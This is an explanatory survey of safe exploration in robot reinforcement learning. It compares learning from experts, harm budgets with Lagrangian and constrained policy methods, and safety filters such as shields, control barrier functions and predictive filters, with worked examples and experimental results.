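expected cost in the real task = expected cost in the laboratory ≤ laboratory budget ≤ real budget

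The third condition is the hardest to meet. A guide that observes its own position and a threat's position does not need the goal's position, because the goal does not affect the danger. But if the real floor is more slippery than the laboratory's, the guide also needs information about the floor's friction.

In the real environment, a second policy, the *student*, learns the actual task. At first the student learns from experience the guide collects, while a penalty pulls it towards the guide's behaviour. Later, either policy can choose the robot's actions. The penalty weakens as the student becomes safe enough to act alone, and eventually disappears. Wang and colleagues' schedule, by contrast, depends only on the number of episodes.

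In their experiments, the student solved the target task without violating the safety constraints, and faster than a learner that started from scratch or adapted a pretrained policy. "Safe" has the weaker sense here, since a limit on expected cost allows a few unsafe actions in an episode. The guide had also already made its mistakes in the laboratory. This is a real gain for a robot with an accurate simulator, and the same guide can train many students for different tasks.

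### Ten demonstrations on a real arm

In *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Asayesh, Darani and colleagues at the robotics company Sanctuary AI counted violations while a physical robot was learning. Their method, TIGER, uses an imitation policy to show the learner where to go but lets the learner choose its own actions.

At regular intervals, the imitation policy looks at the scene and predicts its next few actions. TIGER converts these into a target position and orientation for the robot's hand, a short way ahead. A score m measures how close the hand is to that target:

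m = exp(−λₚ · distance) · exp(−λ_q · angle)

where the two λs set how quickly the score drops with distance and with rotation. It equals 1 when the hand is exactly on target. At each step, the learner receives the change in m as a small extra reward. While the target stays fixed, these changes add up to the final score minus the initial one, so the learner gains nothing by moving back and forth. The main reward still comes from completing the task. The designers scaled it so that a failed attempt can earn at most about two-thirds as much from following the targets as a success earns from the task.

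TIGER also trains the learner on the demonstrations before the arm moves. This *pretraining* lowers the estimated values of actions that don't appear in the demonstrations, which counters the learner's tendency to overrate untried actions. It lowers them less for actions that would bring the hand closer to the imitation policy's target. The first actions on the real robot therefore tend to stay near what the operator did.

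The researchers trained a Franka arm to pick up a block and to open a drawer, using ten demonstrations for each task and two independent training runs per method. They counted a violation when the hand left the safety box defined for that task for several steps in a row, or when the controller failed. The box for the drawer task measured 16 by 22 by 41 centimetres. Each violation ended the episode and reset the robot but added no further penalty.

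Pretraining substantially reduced the early resets. TIGER converged after about 8,000 steps on the block and 7,000 on the drawer, compared with roughly 12,000 for the other methods. Without pretraining, TIGER still learned faster than its closest rival, IBRL, in which the imitation policy proposes actions directly, but it left the box more often. IBRL had fewer early violations partly because it was slower to engage with the task, and a low early count can simply mean that the learner hasn't yet reached the difficult part.

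Performance dropped temporarily when the pretrained learner began to explore on the real robot. Asayesh and colleagues call this a standard problem in moving from recorded data to live learning and list improving the transition as future work. During such a drop, the robot acts on estimates it formed without testing them.

In another baseline, DSRL, the learner cannot leave the expert at all, because the imitation policy stays frozen and the learner only chooses the random input from which that policy generates its actions. DSRL had few violations on the block and drawer tasks. The researchers attribute this to caution inherited from the frozen policy, and add that the same caution can limit improvement. The limit is clearest in their third task, in which the arm picks up an object and inserts it into a slot on a disk. The 50 demonstrations showed only stationary disks. The table gives success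 rates after training, using the better of IBRL's two runs.

| Method | Stationary disk | Rotating disk |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 60% | 10% |
| DSRL | 60% | 20% |
| IBRL | 90% | 77.5% |
| TIGER | 100% | 90% |

TIGER took about three hours per run to learn to hit a moving target, which no operator had demonstrated. DSRL stayed close to the 60% and 10% it started from. But Asayesh and colleagues logged violations only for the block and the drawer, so the clearest gain in performance and the evidence on safety come from different tasks. The violation counts are also rough because each method had only two runs. A safety box measures only where the hand goes, so crushing an object inside the box does not count as a violation.

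### When the expert does damage

Every method in this section treats the expert's behaviour as the safe part. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIEVERSE*, tested whether policies that imitate people deserve that trust. They built a system that measures damage in simulated household tasks. Each object, including the robot, starts with a health of 100 and loses some of it at every step in which it suffers too much force, heat, cold or liquid. For force, the loss is

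damage = Λ · max(load − threshold, 0)

where the threshold is the load the object can bear and Λ reflects how fragile it is.

Human operators demonstrated five tasks by remote control. In half of the recordings they could see each object's health on the screen, and in the other half they saw only the video. A policy trained on all the recordings for wiping a countertop finished the job in every trial, but the health of everything was still above 95 at the end in only 35% of them. The main hazard in this task is that the robot damages itself by pressing too hard, which an operator watching a video cannot feel. The problem also occurs with larger sets of recordings. NVIDIA's GR00T, a large general-purpose robot model, opened a simulated microwave door in 92% of trials, but did so without damage in only 4%.

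A learner that stays close to a policy like the wiping one inherits its faults. The earlier arithmetic assumed that guided actions were harmless. If the wiping policy does damage in 65% of runs, the chance of completing ten runs without damage is about 1 in 36,000, even with no exploration. Removing the random component would also keep the learner from ever discovering a gentler way to wipe.

Defenders of the expert can reply that the learner needs better demonstrations. Balaji and colleagues tried three ways to get them: using only the recordings made with the health display, removing every episode in which some object's health fell below 95, and removing individual moments that led to damage within the next eight steps. All three substantially raised the share of tasks completed safely. The third method keeps the most data but misses mistakes that take more than eight steps to cause damage.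 At the cart's ten steps per second, it would remove the fatal eleventh push, because the fall comes five steps later, but it would keep any mistake that takes a full second to do harm.

The benefit carried over to a real Franka arm. In 20 trials of shelving a cereal box and pouring water, a policy trained on filtered episodes completed the task safely 13 times, while a policy trained only on recordings made without the health display did so once. Counting unsafe completions too, their completion rates were similar (75% and 70%). Filtering does not explain all of the difference in safety, because the filtered set also included recordings made with the display.

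In at least one case, changing the data worked better than steering a flawed expert afterwards. On the simulated shelving task, the researchers applied DSRL, with a penalty for damage, to the policy trained without health information, and safe completion rose from 13% to 33%. On a different task, moving a cup of water, they let reinforcement learning change the policy itself, and safe completion rose from 20% to 100%. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the results fit the pattern on the rotating disk, where the method that could not depart from its expert's behaviour also improved least.

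Filtering demonstrations requires a measure of damage, and the expert doesn't provide one. In the simulator, someone has to specify how much force, heat or water each object can take, and the formulas only approximate how things break. A real cereal box or laptop has no health reading, so in the trials on the Franka arm the researchers judged safety by visible signs, such as a toppled bottle or water on the keyboard.

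## The view that harm should be kept within a budget

Even when a robot learns from an expert, its owner doesn't know how much damage to expect while it learns. Supporters of a harm budget argue that some risk is unavoidable, because any robot that moves to do useful work could hit something. They therefore think the owner should state how much harm is acceptable and have the robot find the best policy within that limit.

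OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and the fares are high enough, reckless driving is profitable. Under a budget, the designers choose an acceptable collision rate and adjust the fine until the car meets it.

Choosing a fixed penalty is hard. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained a simulated four-legged robot that was rewarded for running in a wide circle and penalized for leaving a smaller safe area. With a penalty coefficient of 1, it accumulated massive penalties. With a coefficient of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a designer cannot work out the right penalty from the desired level of safety before training.

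They also argue that a separate cost function is easier to reuse. A rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product is of little use for the next. Critics object that someone still has to write the cost function, and that a mistake in it can make the robot unsafe. Ray and colleagues reply that methods that learn rewards from human judgements can also learn costs.

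### What a budget permits

In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) with a single cost, the problem is to

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r(π) is the expected return of policy π, J_c(π) is its expected cost, discounted in the same way, and d is the budget. A policy that meets the limit is *feasible*.

Because the limit applies to an average, the best feasible policy may choose between actions at random. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives a small example with a budget of 0.5, in which the best feasible policy picks an unsafe action half the time and a safe one the other half. A filter that always blocked the unsafe action would rule this policy out.

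Suppose the cost counts violations and the budget is 0.1 per episode. Over 1,000 episodes, the learner may then cause up to 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 violations on average without ever exceeding its budget. As with the cart, the budget also limits the probability of a violation. The general rule is Markov's inequality: for a cost C that is never negative and any positive number a,

P(C ≥ a) ≤ E[C] / a

With a = 1, the chance of any violation in one episode is at most 10%. That limit is too high if a single violation wrecks the robot. At 10% per episode, the robot has about a 1% chance of surviving 44 independent episodes. Keeping the total risk below 1% over 1,000 episodes would require a budget of about 0.00001, and the owner would need roughly 300,000 episodes without a violation to confirm with 95% confidence that the risk per episode is that low.

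Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that expected cost does not distinguish rare severe events from frequent mild ones. Suppose one robot brushes a padded wall once every ten episodes, and another touches nothing in 999 episodes and strikes the wall 100 times in the thousandth. If each contact adds one unit of cost, both robots have an expected cost of 0.1 per episode.

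Supporters of the budget can reply by limiting the *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) instead. The CVaR at level α is the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes. For the two robots, it is as follows.

| Measure | Frequent light contact | One rare disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all episodes | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average over the worst 50% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average over the worst 10% | 1 | 1 |
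| Average over the worst 1% | 1 | 10 |

A limit of 2 on the worst 1% of episodes would allow the first robot and rule out the second. A limit on the worst 10% would either allow both or rule out both, so to choose the percentage, the designer needs some idea of how rare the disaster is. The disaster also has to appear in the learner's data. If it happens once in 1,000 episodes, a batch of 500 contains none about 61% of the time, and the estimated risk is then zero.

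Researchers have built CVaR into standard algorithms. *TRC* (2023) adds it to methods that limit the size of each policy update, and WCSAC replaces expected cost with CVaR. Eckel and colleagues tested WCSAC at a CVaR level of 0.5, which its designers had found to work best overall. At that level, WCSAC would treat the two robots alike.

Eckel and colleagues proposed another measure for training, the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps as a share of the episode. They argue that brief crossings of a boundary do less harm than a long stay beyond it and give the learner more information about where the boundary is. This makes sense for a robot that can leave a restricted area after entering it, but not for the cart, which can't return once it crosses the table edge.

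### Raising the penalty until the budget holds

The most common way to solve a CMDP is the *Lagrangian method*, which replaces the limit with an adjustable penalty. The penalty per unit of cost is the *multiplier* λ, and the learner works with the combined score

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ · (J_c(π) − d)

Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and estimate its return and cost.
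2. Change the policy to increase J_r − λ · J_c.
3. Update the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + α · (J_c − d)), where α is a learning rate.

The multiplier rises while the cost exceeds the budget and falls while the cost is below it.

Suppose a delivery robot can save nine steps, worth 9 units of reward, by crossing a wet floor. The crossing takes four unsafe steps, but the budget allows only one per trip. The shortcut is worth taking while λ is below 9/4 = 2.25. Let λ start at 0 and α be 0.1, and assume that the learner immediately adopts the better route for the current λ.

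In the first batch the robot takes the shortcut, exceeds its budget by three unsafe steps per trip, and λ rises to 0.3. After eight such batches, λ reaches 2.4 and the robot switches to the long way round. It now takes no unsafe steps, so λ falls by 0.1 per batch. After two batches λ is 2.2 and the robot goes back to the shortcut. From then on it uses the shortcut in one batch out of four. Its long-run average is exactly one unsafe step per trip, but in any given batch it takes either four per trip or none.

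The early violations are built into the method. As long as λ stays above zero, its value is

λ = starting value + α × (total excess cost so far)

A multiplier that starts at zero can therefore reach 2.4 only after the learner has exceeded its budget. With 30 trips per batch, the delivery robot first makes 240 trips across the wet floor and takes 720 more unsafe steps than its budget allowed. Achiam and colleagues note that the policy is guaranteed to meet the limit only once training has converged.

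A larger α shortens this phase but makes λ overshoot. With α = 1, the robot changes route after one batch, but λ later swings as high as 5. Another option is a high starting multiplier. When Achiam and colleagues started it at 1,000 in two simple tasks, the learner met the constraint but could lose much of its return. They add that a high starting value may protect the robot only temporarily. In one of their tasks, a four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run, at around the 350th update, and the cost then rose faster than the multiplier could increase.

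Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, describe the multiplier as what control engineers call an integral controller, which responds to accumulated error and so lags behind the current error. An earlier remedy, the PID Lagrangian method, also responds to the current error and to how fast it is changing. Zhang and colleagues add a running estimate of disturbances, such as the effect of a change in policy, and correct for them. The table gives the percentage of training in which two common algorithms, PPO and TRPO, exceeded the cost limit in two simulated driving tasks.

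| Multiplier rule | PPO, CarPush | PPO, RacecarGoal | TRPO, CarPush | TRPO, RacecarGoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 68% | 81% | 55% | 64% |
| PID | 62% | 72% | 45% | 49% |
| ADRC (the new method) | 42% | 47% | 29% | 34% |

The improvement is large, but the best combination still exceeded the limit for more than a quarter of training. This is partly deliberate, because the new method starts with the untrained policy's cost as its target and gradually lowers that target to the final budget. Enforcing the final budget from the start tends to cause oscillation.

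### Limiting the cost of each update

Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy used during training to respect the limit. Their method, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), starts from a policy that meets the limit and changes it in small steps. At each step, it looks for the policy with the highest estimated return whose estimated cost stays within the budget and which lies inside a *trust region* around the old policy. The size of this region, δ, is the maximum average Kullback–Leibler divergence allowed between the two policies, a measure of how much their action probabilities differ.

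The trust region matters because the learner has data only from the old policy. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), a recent successor, describes the estimates as first-order approximations. They match the true return and cost, and the slopes of both, at the current policy, and they become less reliable further away. Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on the resulting error. If the learner solves each step exactly, the new policy's cost satisfies

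J_c(new) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, when the new policy chooses one action and the old policy chooses the rest.

The second term can be large. Eckel and colleagues ran CPO with δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. If ε is 0.1, the formula allows the cost to exceed the budget by 140. With a cost of at most 1 per step, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the bound adds no restriction. To limit the excess to 1, δ would have to be about 20,000 times smaller. Achiam and colleagues knew that a fully guaranteed update would take steps too small to be practical, and chose the trust region to allow larger ones.

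The working algorithm departs further from the theorem. It treats return and cost as linear near the current policy and the divergence as quadratic, and it estimates all three from a limited sample of episodes. A final check shortens the step until the estimated cost fits the budget, but this check uses the same sample. If errors still produce a policy that is over budget and no permitted step satisfies the constraint, the algorithm takes a recovery step aimed only at reducing cost, but by then the robot has already used the over-budget policy. As an extra margin, Achiam and colleagues added to the cost a learned prediction of the chance of soon entering an unsafe state.

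In their simulations, CPO kept the cost close to the limit for a point mass, a four-legged robot and a simple humanoid, while a Lagrangian-style method often overshot or undershot it. The extra margin almost completely made up for the approximation errors. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues still conclude that trust-region methods don't formally guarantee that an update is safe, even late in training.

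### Safety Gym and its successors

Two years later, Ray and colleagues tested CPO on harder tasks in Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments they released in 2019. It has three robots: a simple point, a two-wheeled car and a four-legged machine called Doggo. Each has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box among obstacles that include fragile vases and moving objects. The robots, tasks and two levels of difficulty combine to make 18 environments with constraints. The layout changes at random in every episode, so a learner can't memorise a safe path. Each step with an unsafe interaction counts as 1 against the budget, which the experiments set at 25 per episode of 1,000 steps.

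The point and car robots each trained for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes, so either could have spent 250,000 steps in unsafe interactions and still met the budget on average. Ray and colleagues recommended reporting the *cost rate*, the average cost per step over all of training, alongside the final policy's cost. The table gives their averages over the 18 environments, with unconstrained PPO set to 1.

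| Method | Return | Final cost above budget | Cost rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods kept harm close to the budget but gave up a lot of return, while CPO exceeded the budget in almost every environment. Ray and colleagues attributed this to approximation errors in CPO, although they had also left out the learned margin that helped it in 2017. On the Doggo robot, the Lagrangian methods earned almost no return, even though unconstrained learners could make it walk.

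Each result came from only three training runs per environment. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) found that, on a newer benchmark, three runs typically left the average score uncertain by about 40% either way. CPO and the Lagrangian methods differ in final cost by much more than that, and across many environments, but smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

Safety-Gymnasium extended Safety Gym in 2023. *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses tasks from it in which the costs include touching or moving hazards, leaving a safe region and breaking a speed limit. CRAX runs much faster than either, which let Tomilin and colleagues train seven constrained methods for 500 million steps each, with ten runs per task. They used eight tasks at three levels of difficulty and called a policy safe if its average cost was below 25.

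PPO with a Lagrangian was safe in 96% of the 24 combinations, the highest share, but earned the most reward among the safe methods in only two of them. P3O, which increases a cost penalty when the learner breaks the limit, earned the most in eight and was safe in 71%. No method was best overall. Safety was harder to achieve when the robots learned from camera images. These safety scores describe the trained policies, and a policy that averages 24 unsafe steps per episode counts as safe.

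*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports how much individual episodes varied, which such averages hide. Researchers trained a simulated car with PPO and a Lagrangian, then ran the finished policies for 1,200 episodes. The car exceeded its budget in 20.8% of episodes, and in most of those (13.2% of the total) the harm was more than four times the budget. Adding signals from a model that interprets images and text made no detectable difference.

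### Learning without exceeding the budget

A stricter version of the budget view requires every policy the learner uses to be feasible:

J_c(πₙ) ≤ d for every episode n

A learner may perform poorly while it learns, but it has to be safe from the first episode, when it has no data to show which policies are feasible. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) regard this as the central difficulty of safe exploration in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*.

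Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, assume that the learner starts with a *baseline policy* and knows its expected cost, d_b, which is below the budget. They regard such an assumption as necessary, because a learner that knows nothing about its surroundings may break the limit as soon as it explores. The baseline can perform poorly, and it needn't visit every state. Their algorithm, DOPE, uses it as follows:

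1. Follow the baseline for a fixed number of episodes and count how often each action leads from one state to another.
2. From these counts, estimate the costs, the rewards and the transition probabilities, each with a margin of error that shrinks as the count grows.
3. Be pessimistic about cost, by adding the margins to the estimated cost of each state and action.
4. Be optimistic about reward, by adding a bonus for actions with few trials and planning with the most favourable transition probabilities that fit the data.
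5. Choose the policy with the highest optimistic return whose pessimistic cost is within the budget, run it for one episode, and return to step 2.

Pessimism keeps the learner away from actions it has rarely tried. Suppose an action's estimated cost is 0.02 and the learner adds a margin of 0.5/√n after n trials. It counts the cost as 0.27 after four trials and as 0.045 after 400. An action that would once have put a plan over budget can therefore become allowable, even though its true cost has not changed. Optimism gives the learner a reason to collect the trials that shrink the margin. Bura and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm with pessimism about cost and a weaker form of optimism kept to its baseline for long periods.

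If the true costs and probabilities lie within the margins, a policy's true expected cost can't exceed its pessimistic cost, so every policy the algorithm selects is feasible. Bura and colleagues prove that this holds in all episodes at once with probability at least 1 − 5δ, where δ here is a small number that the designer chooses. They also prove that the total return lost through learning grows only with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

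Both results held in small simulations, including one in which a wireless station chooses between a fast and a slow service for streaming media. DOPE never exceeded the limit on expected cost, while a purely optimistic algorithm exceeded it substantially. Starting from a more cautious baseline slowed learning only slightly.

The guarantee is still about an average, so a feasible policy can have a disastrous episode. DOPE also needs a great deal of data. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of episodes on the baseline grows as

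S² · A · H⁴ / (d − d_b)²

for S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. The streaming task has 21 states, 2 actions, 10 steps, a budget of 5 and a baseline cost of 1, which gives about 550,000. For the seven-joint arm with ten million positions, S² alone is 10¹⁴. If the baseline costs nearly as much as the budget allows, the denominator approaches zero and the learner may never leave the baseline.

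Bura and colleagues limited their work to problems small enough to represent in a table and left neural networks to later research. Wendl and colleagues have since extended the idea to robots with continuous movements. Their algorithm, SOOPER, learns a model of the robot's motion and hands control to a cautious fallback policy when the harm so far plus a pessimistic forecast of further harm reaches the budget. SOOPER also needs a safe policy to start from. An expert could supply one, but the owner would first have to establish that its behaviour stays within the budget. The countertop-wiping policy, which did damage in 65% of its runs, might well not.

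## The view that unsafe actions should be blocked before they are taken

In the gripper example, the risk at each exposed step was the random component multiplied by the hazardous share of the available actions. An expert reduces this risk by making random actions rarer, whereas a *safety filter* reduces the hazardous share by checking each proposed action and replacing any that could lead to a violation. If the filter catches every such action, the hazardous share falls to zero, and the learner could act at random on half of its steps without hitting the wall. The filter also stops hazardous greedy actions whose value the learner has overestimated.

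A filter also works from the first step, whereas the delivery robot crossed the wet floor 240 times before its penalty was high enough to stop it. But a filter requires knowledge of the hazards in advance, and filtering methods differ mainly in how they express that knowledge.

### Choosing the actions in advance

A designer can build safety into the set of actions available to a learner. Singh, Barto and colleagues (1993), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Motion Planning*, used knowledge of the problem to design the actions from which a learner composes its policy. Their set ruled out most unacceptable policies, so exploration led to fewer failures.

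For the cart, a designer might replace pushing, coasting and braking with three complete driving rules, one cautious, one moderate and one fast. If every rule starts braking while the cart can still stop, the learner can switch between them at random without sending the cart over the edge. However, the best policy may not be a combination of these rules. Singh and colleagues accepted that their learner might find an inferior solution and argued that this was a reasonable trade in many problems.

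### Shields computed from a specification

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, showed how to compute a filter automatically from a formal statement of what must never happen. They called it a *shield*. The computation has five steps:

1. The designer writes the safety requirement in temporal logic, and software converts it into an automaton.
2. The designer supplies an *abstraction*, a coarse model with finitely many states that allows for everything the real surroundings might do.
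3. Software combines the two into a game. The environment chooses what happens next, the robot chooses an action, and the robot loses if it breaks the requirement.
4. Software finds every state from which the robot can avoid losing forever, whatever the environment does. These states form a *safe set*.
5. In each state, the shield allows only the actions that are certain to keep the robot in the safe set.

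A standard way to carry out the fourth step is to delete the losing states, then delete every state where every action might lead to a deleted state, and repeat until nothing changes. This is how a shield handles points of no return. For the cart, the state after eleven pushes is deleted in the fifth round.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, users draw off up to 1 litre per second, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The resulting shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres if nobody draws water. When the level is low, it keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres. The software calculated both thresholds, which were not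 in the specification, by working out the future water levels that each valve setting could lead to.

The designer can place a shield before or after the learner. A *preemptive* shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-posed* shield lets the learner propose anything and replaces the proposal only if it is unsafe. The learner can also rank several actions, and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one. In a grid world with a moving opponent, only a learner that ranked three actions and received no penalty for unsafe proposals found the best path.

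Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shields enforce the specification as long as the abstraction is correct, and that the shields block an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the abstraction. In one experiment, a simulated car learned to drive around a block. The shield took two seconds to compute. The shielded car never crashed during training, while an unshielded one was still crashing at the end.

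The shield was quick to compute because its abstraction recorded only which sides of the car were close to a wall. Such an abstraction must describe whatever affects safety, though it can omit the rest. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for this abstraction the main downside of their approach and argue that it is unavoidable whenever the set of safe actions depends on the state.

### Shields that allow some risk

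A classical shield blocks any action that has even a tiny chance of leading to a violation. On a slippery floor, this could rule out nearly every movement. Researchers therefore developed *probabilistic shields*, which are meant to keep the chance of a violation below a limit rather than at zero. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, found that the standard version does not do this.

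The standard version, the *δ-shield*, compares each action with the safest one available. It blocks an action only if the action raises the lowest achievable risk by more than a set factor. With the numbers from one of Heck and colleagues' examples, a robot might have to cross three icy stretches for an owner who accepts a 20% chance of a fall. On each of the first two stretches, the robot can take a safe path or a shortcut with a 10% chance of a fall. On the third, the chance is 10% whatever the robot does.

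| Shortcuts taken | Chance of a fall |
|---|---|
| none | 10% |
| one | 19% |
| both | 27.1% |

Suppose the factor is two. At each of the first two stretches, taking the shortcut and then behaving as safely as possible raises the risk from 10% to 19%, which is less than double. The δ-shield therefore allows both shortcuts, and the total risk exceeds the limit. The second shortcut is acceptable only if the robot didn't take the first, but a δ-shield keeps no record of earlier actions.

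In a simulated power-management task, a variant of the δ-shield blocked none of the actions of an agent that ignored safety. The chance of a violation stayed at 47.9%, well above the 5% limit.

Heck and colleagues also proved that, for limits between zero and one on the probability of a violation, some problems have no shield that is both safe and *permissive*, which means that it never interferes with a policy that is already safe. A classical shield is both when the limit is zero. Suppose the limit is 50% and a coin toss sends a robot into a left or a right corridor, where it can choose a safe action or one that is certain to end in a violation. A policy that takes the unsafe action in only one corridor meets the limit, so a permissive shield has to allow that action in each. But the shield then also allows a policy that takes the unsafe action in both corridors, which always ends in a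 violation.

The shield has information only about the corridor the robot has entered, so blocking the reckless action there may interfere with an acceptable policy. To avoid all such interference, the shield would have to allow the reckless action in both corridors, which would make it unsafe.

A designer can settle this by deciding in advance where to allow risk, for example only on the left. Heck and colleagues build such shields from records of an agent's choices. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions and add recorded choices one at a time, keeping each only if the worst policy the shield would then allow still meets the limit. In a drone-delivery simulation with a 20% risk limit, a classical shield allowed 21% of a reward-seeking agent's choices. A shield built from records allowed 66%, and the agent's risk was exactly 20%. The shield can also be expanded while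 the agent is running, but only between episodes, because updating it after every step can allow an unsafe policy. All these guarantees assume the designer knows the exact probabilities of the decision process.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues designed PROSH for cases where nobody knows these probabilities. It limits expected cost, not the chance of a violation. PROSH attaches a remaining risk budget to every state and trains a *critic*, which estimates the lowest expected cost that can follow each action. The learner assigns part of the budget to each action it might take. If its plan needs more than the budget allows, the shield mixes in the action the critic rates as safest. Leaving out discounting, the safest action gets an extra probability of

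λ = (planned cost − budget) / (planned cost − cost of the safest action)

Suppose the learner's plan has an expected cost of 0.8, the remaining budget is 0.5 and the safest action costs 0.2. Then λ is (0.5 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 0.5. The robot follows the learner's plan half the time and takes the safest action otherwise, so its average cost equals the budget of 0.5.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved an upper bound on PROSH's expected cost that holds throughout training and depends only on the critic's accuracy. They also proved that, in a deterministic environment, the shield still allows the best policy within the budget. But an untrained critic can be badly wrong, so the bound is weakest at the start of training.

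### Control barrier functions

A shield that lists states and actions doesn't suit a motor that accepts any force within a range. Control engineers often use a *control barrier function* instead. This is a function h of the state that is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside it. The filter limits how much h may fall in one step:

h(next state) ≥ ρ · h(present state)

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. If h starts at zero or above and the filter always finds an action that meets this condition, h can never become negative.

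For the cart, a suitable function is the distance to the edge minus the stopping distance:

h = d − v²/4

with d in metres and v in metres per second. This is how far from the edge the cart would come to rest if it braked now. Let ρ be 0.5, so that a single step may use up at most half of that margin. The table shows what happens when the learner proposes another push.

| Pushes so far | h now | Lowest h permitted next | h after another push | Result |
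|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.38 | permitted |
| 9 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0 | replaced |

The filter replaces the tenth push with the nearest permitted action. If u₀ is the acceleration the learner proposes, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise (u − u₀)² subject to h(next state) ≥ ρ · h(present state)

Suppose the motor can produce any acceleration between −2 and 2 metres per second squared. After a step of a tenth of a second,

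h(next state) = h − (2 + u) · (0.05v + 0.0025u)

With h = 0.38 and v = 1.8, the largest u that keeps the next h at 0.19 or above is about 0.1, so the filter reduces the full push of 2 to that value. If the cart has only its three original actions, the nearest permitted one is coasting, which leaves h at 0.20. Braking keeps h constant, so the cart then stops 20 centimetres from the edge, exactly at its mark, and the filter has not slowed the fastest successful run.

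How early the filter intervenes depends on ρ. It would already block the fifth push if ρ were 0.9, but would permit the tenth if ρ were zero, and the cart would then have to brake immediately to stop exactly at the edge.

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that needs no optimisation software. It treats the robot as a point whose velocity the learner commands, and h is the distance from that point to the nearest obstacle. The condition then limits the speed of approach to α · h, where α is a constant. If the robot is 0.5 metres away and α is 2 per second, it may approach at no more than 1 metre per second. If the learner commands 1.5 metres per second towards the obstacle and 1 metre per second sideways, the filter cuts the approach to 1 metre per second and leaves the sideways movement unchanged. A single formula gives the filtered velocity, so it is practical to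 filter 4,096 simulated robots in parallel. The formula treats time as continuous, so it is reliable only when the time steps are short, typically a hundredth of a second or less.

This example also shows how a barrier filter can get a robot stuck. If the learner steers straight at an obstacle, its command has no sideways component, so the filter slows the robot until it stops in front of the obstacle. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* lists such deadlocks among the open problems of hard filtering. Another is feasibility, since there may be no action that satisfies the condition when limits conflict or the motors are too weak.

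The designer also has to find h, which takes one line of algebra for the cart but is much harder for most robots. Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that finding h can be difficult even when the designer knows all the limits, and that most barrier methods rely on a model of the robot. Their method learns both the model and h while the robot operates, using a sensor that detects which nearby states are safe. They bound the probability that the robot leaves the safe set within a fixed number of steps.

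### Checking that a safe plan remains

A *predictive safety filter* checks each proposed action by planning ahead, so it doesn't need a formula for the safe set. It uses a model of the robot to search for a plan that starts with the proposed action, breaks no limit and ends in a state where a known controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely. If such a plan exists, the robot may take the proposed action. Otherwise, the filter finds the safe plan whose first action is closest to the proposed one, and the robot takes that action instead. The filter then searches again at the next step.

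For the cart, the final state can be standing still on the table. After nine pushes, the filter permits a tenth because the cart could follow it with ten steps of braking and stop exactly at the edge. It rejects an eleventh because no plan would then keep the cart on the table. But the filter has to check enough steps ahead. In five steps, the cart can slow by at most 1 metre per second, so a filter that checks only five steps beyond the proposed action will reject any action that leaves the cart moving faster than that, even in the middle of the table.

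Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tested such a filter on a simulated Crazyflie drone. The drone had to fly a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted area. The filter predicted 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds, ahead. It tracked all the states the drone might reach if the model was wrong by up to a fixed amount, rather than a single path.

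Without the filter, the drone broke a limit on 82.8% of training steps. The best fixed penalty for violations reduced this to 67.0%, and the filter reduced it to 0.22%. The remaining violations occurred because the researchers let the filter exceed the limits slightly, with a penalty for doing so, so that it would always find a solution. They also trained controllers for a physical drone in a more realistic simulator, where the filter's model predicted the drone's movements less accurately. There, the filtered learners broke a limit on 2.7% to 11.9% of steps, depending on their settings, compared with 47.7% for a learner with neither a filter nor a penalty.

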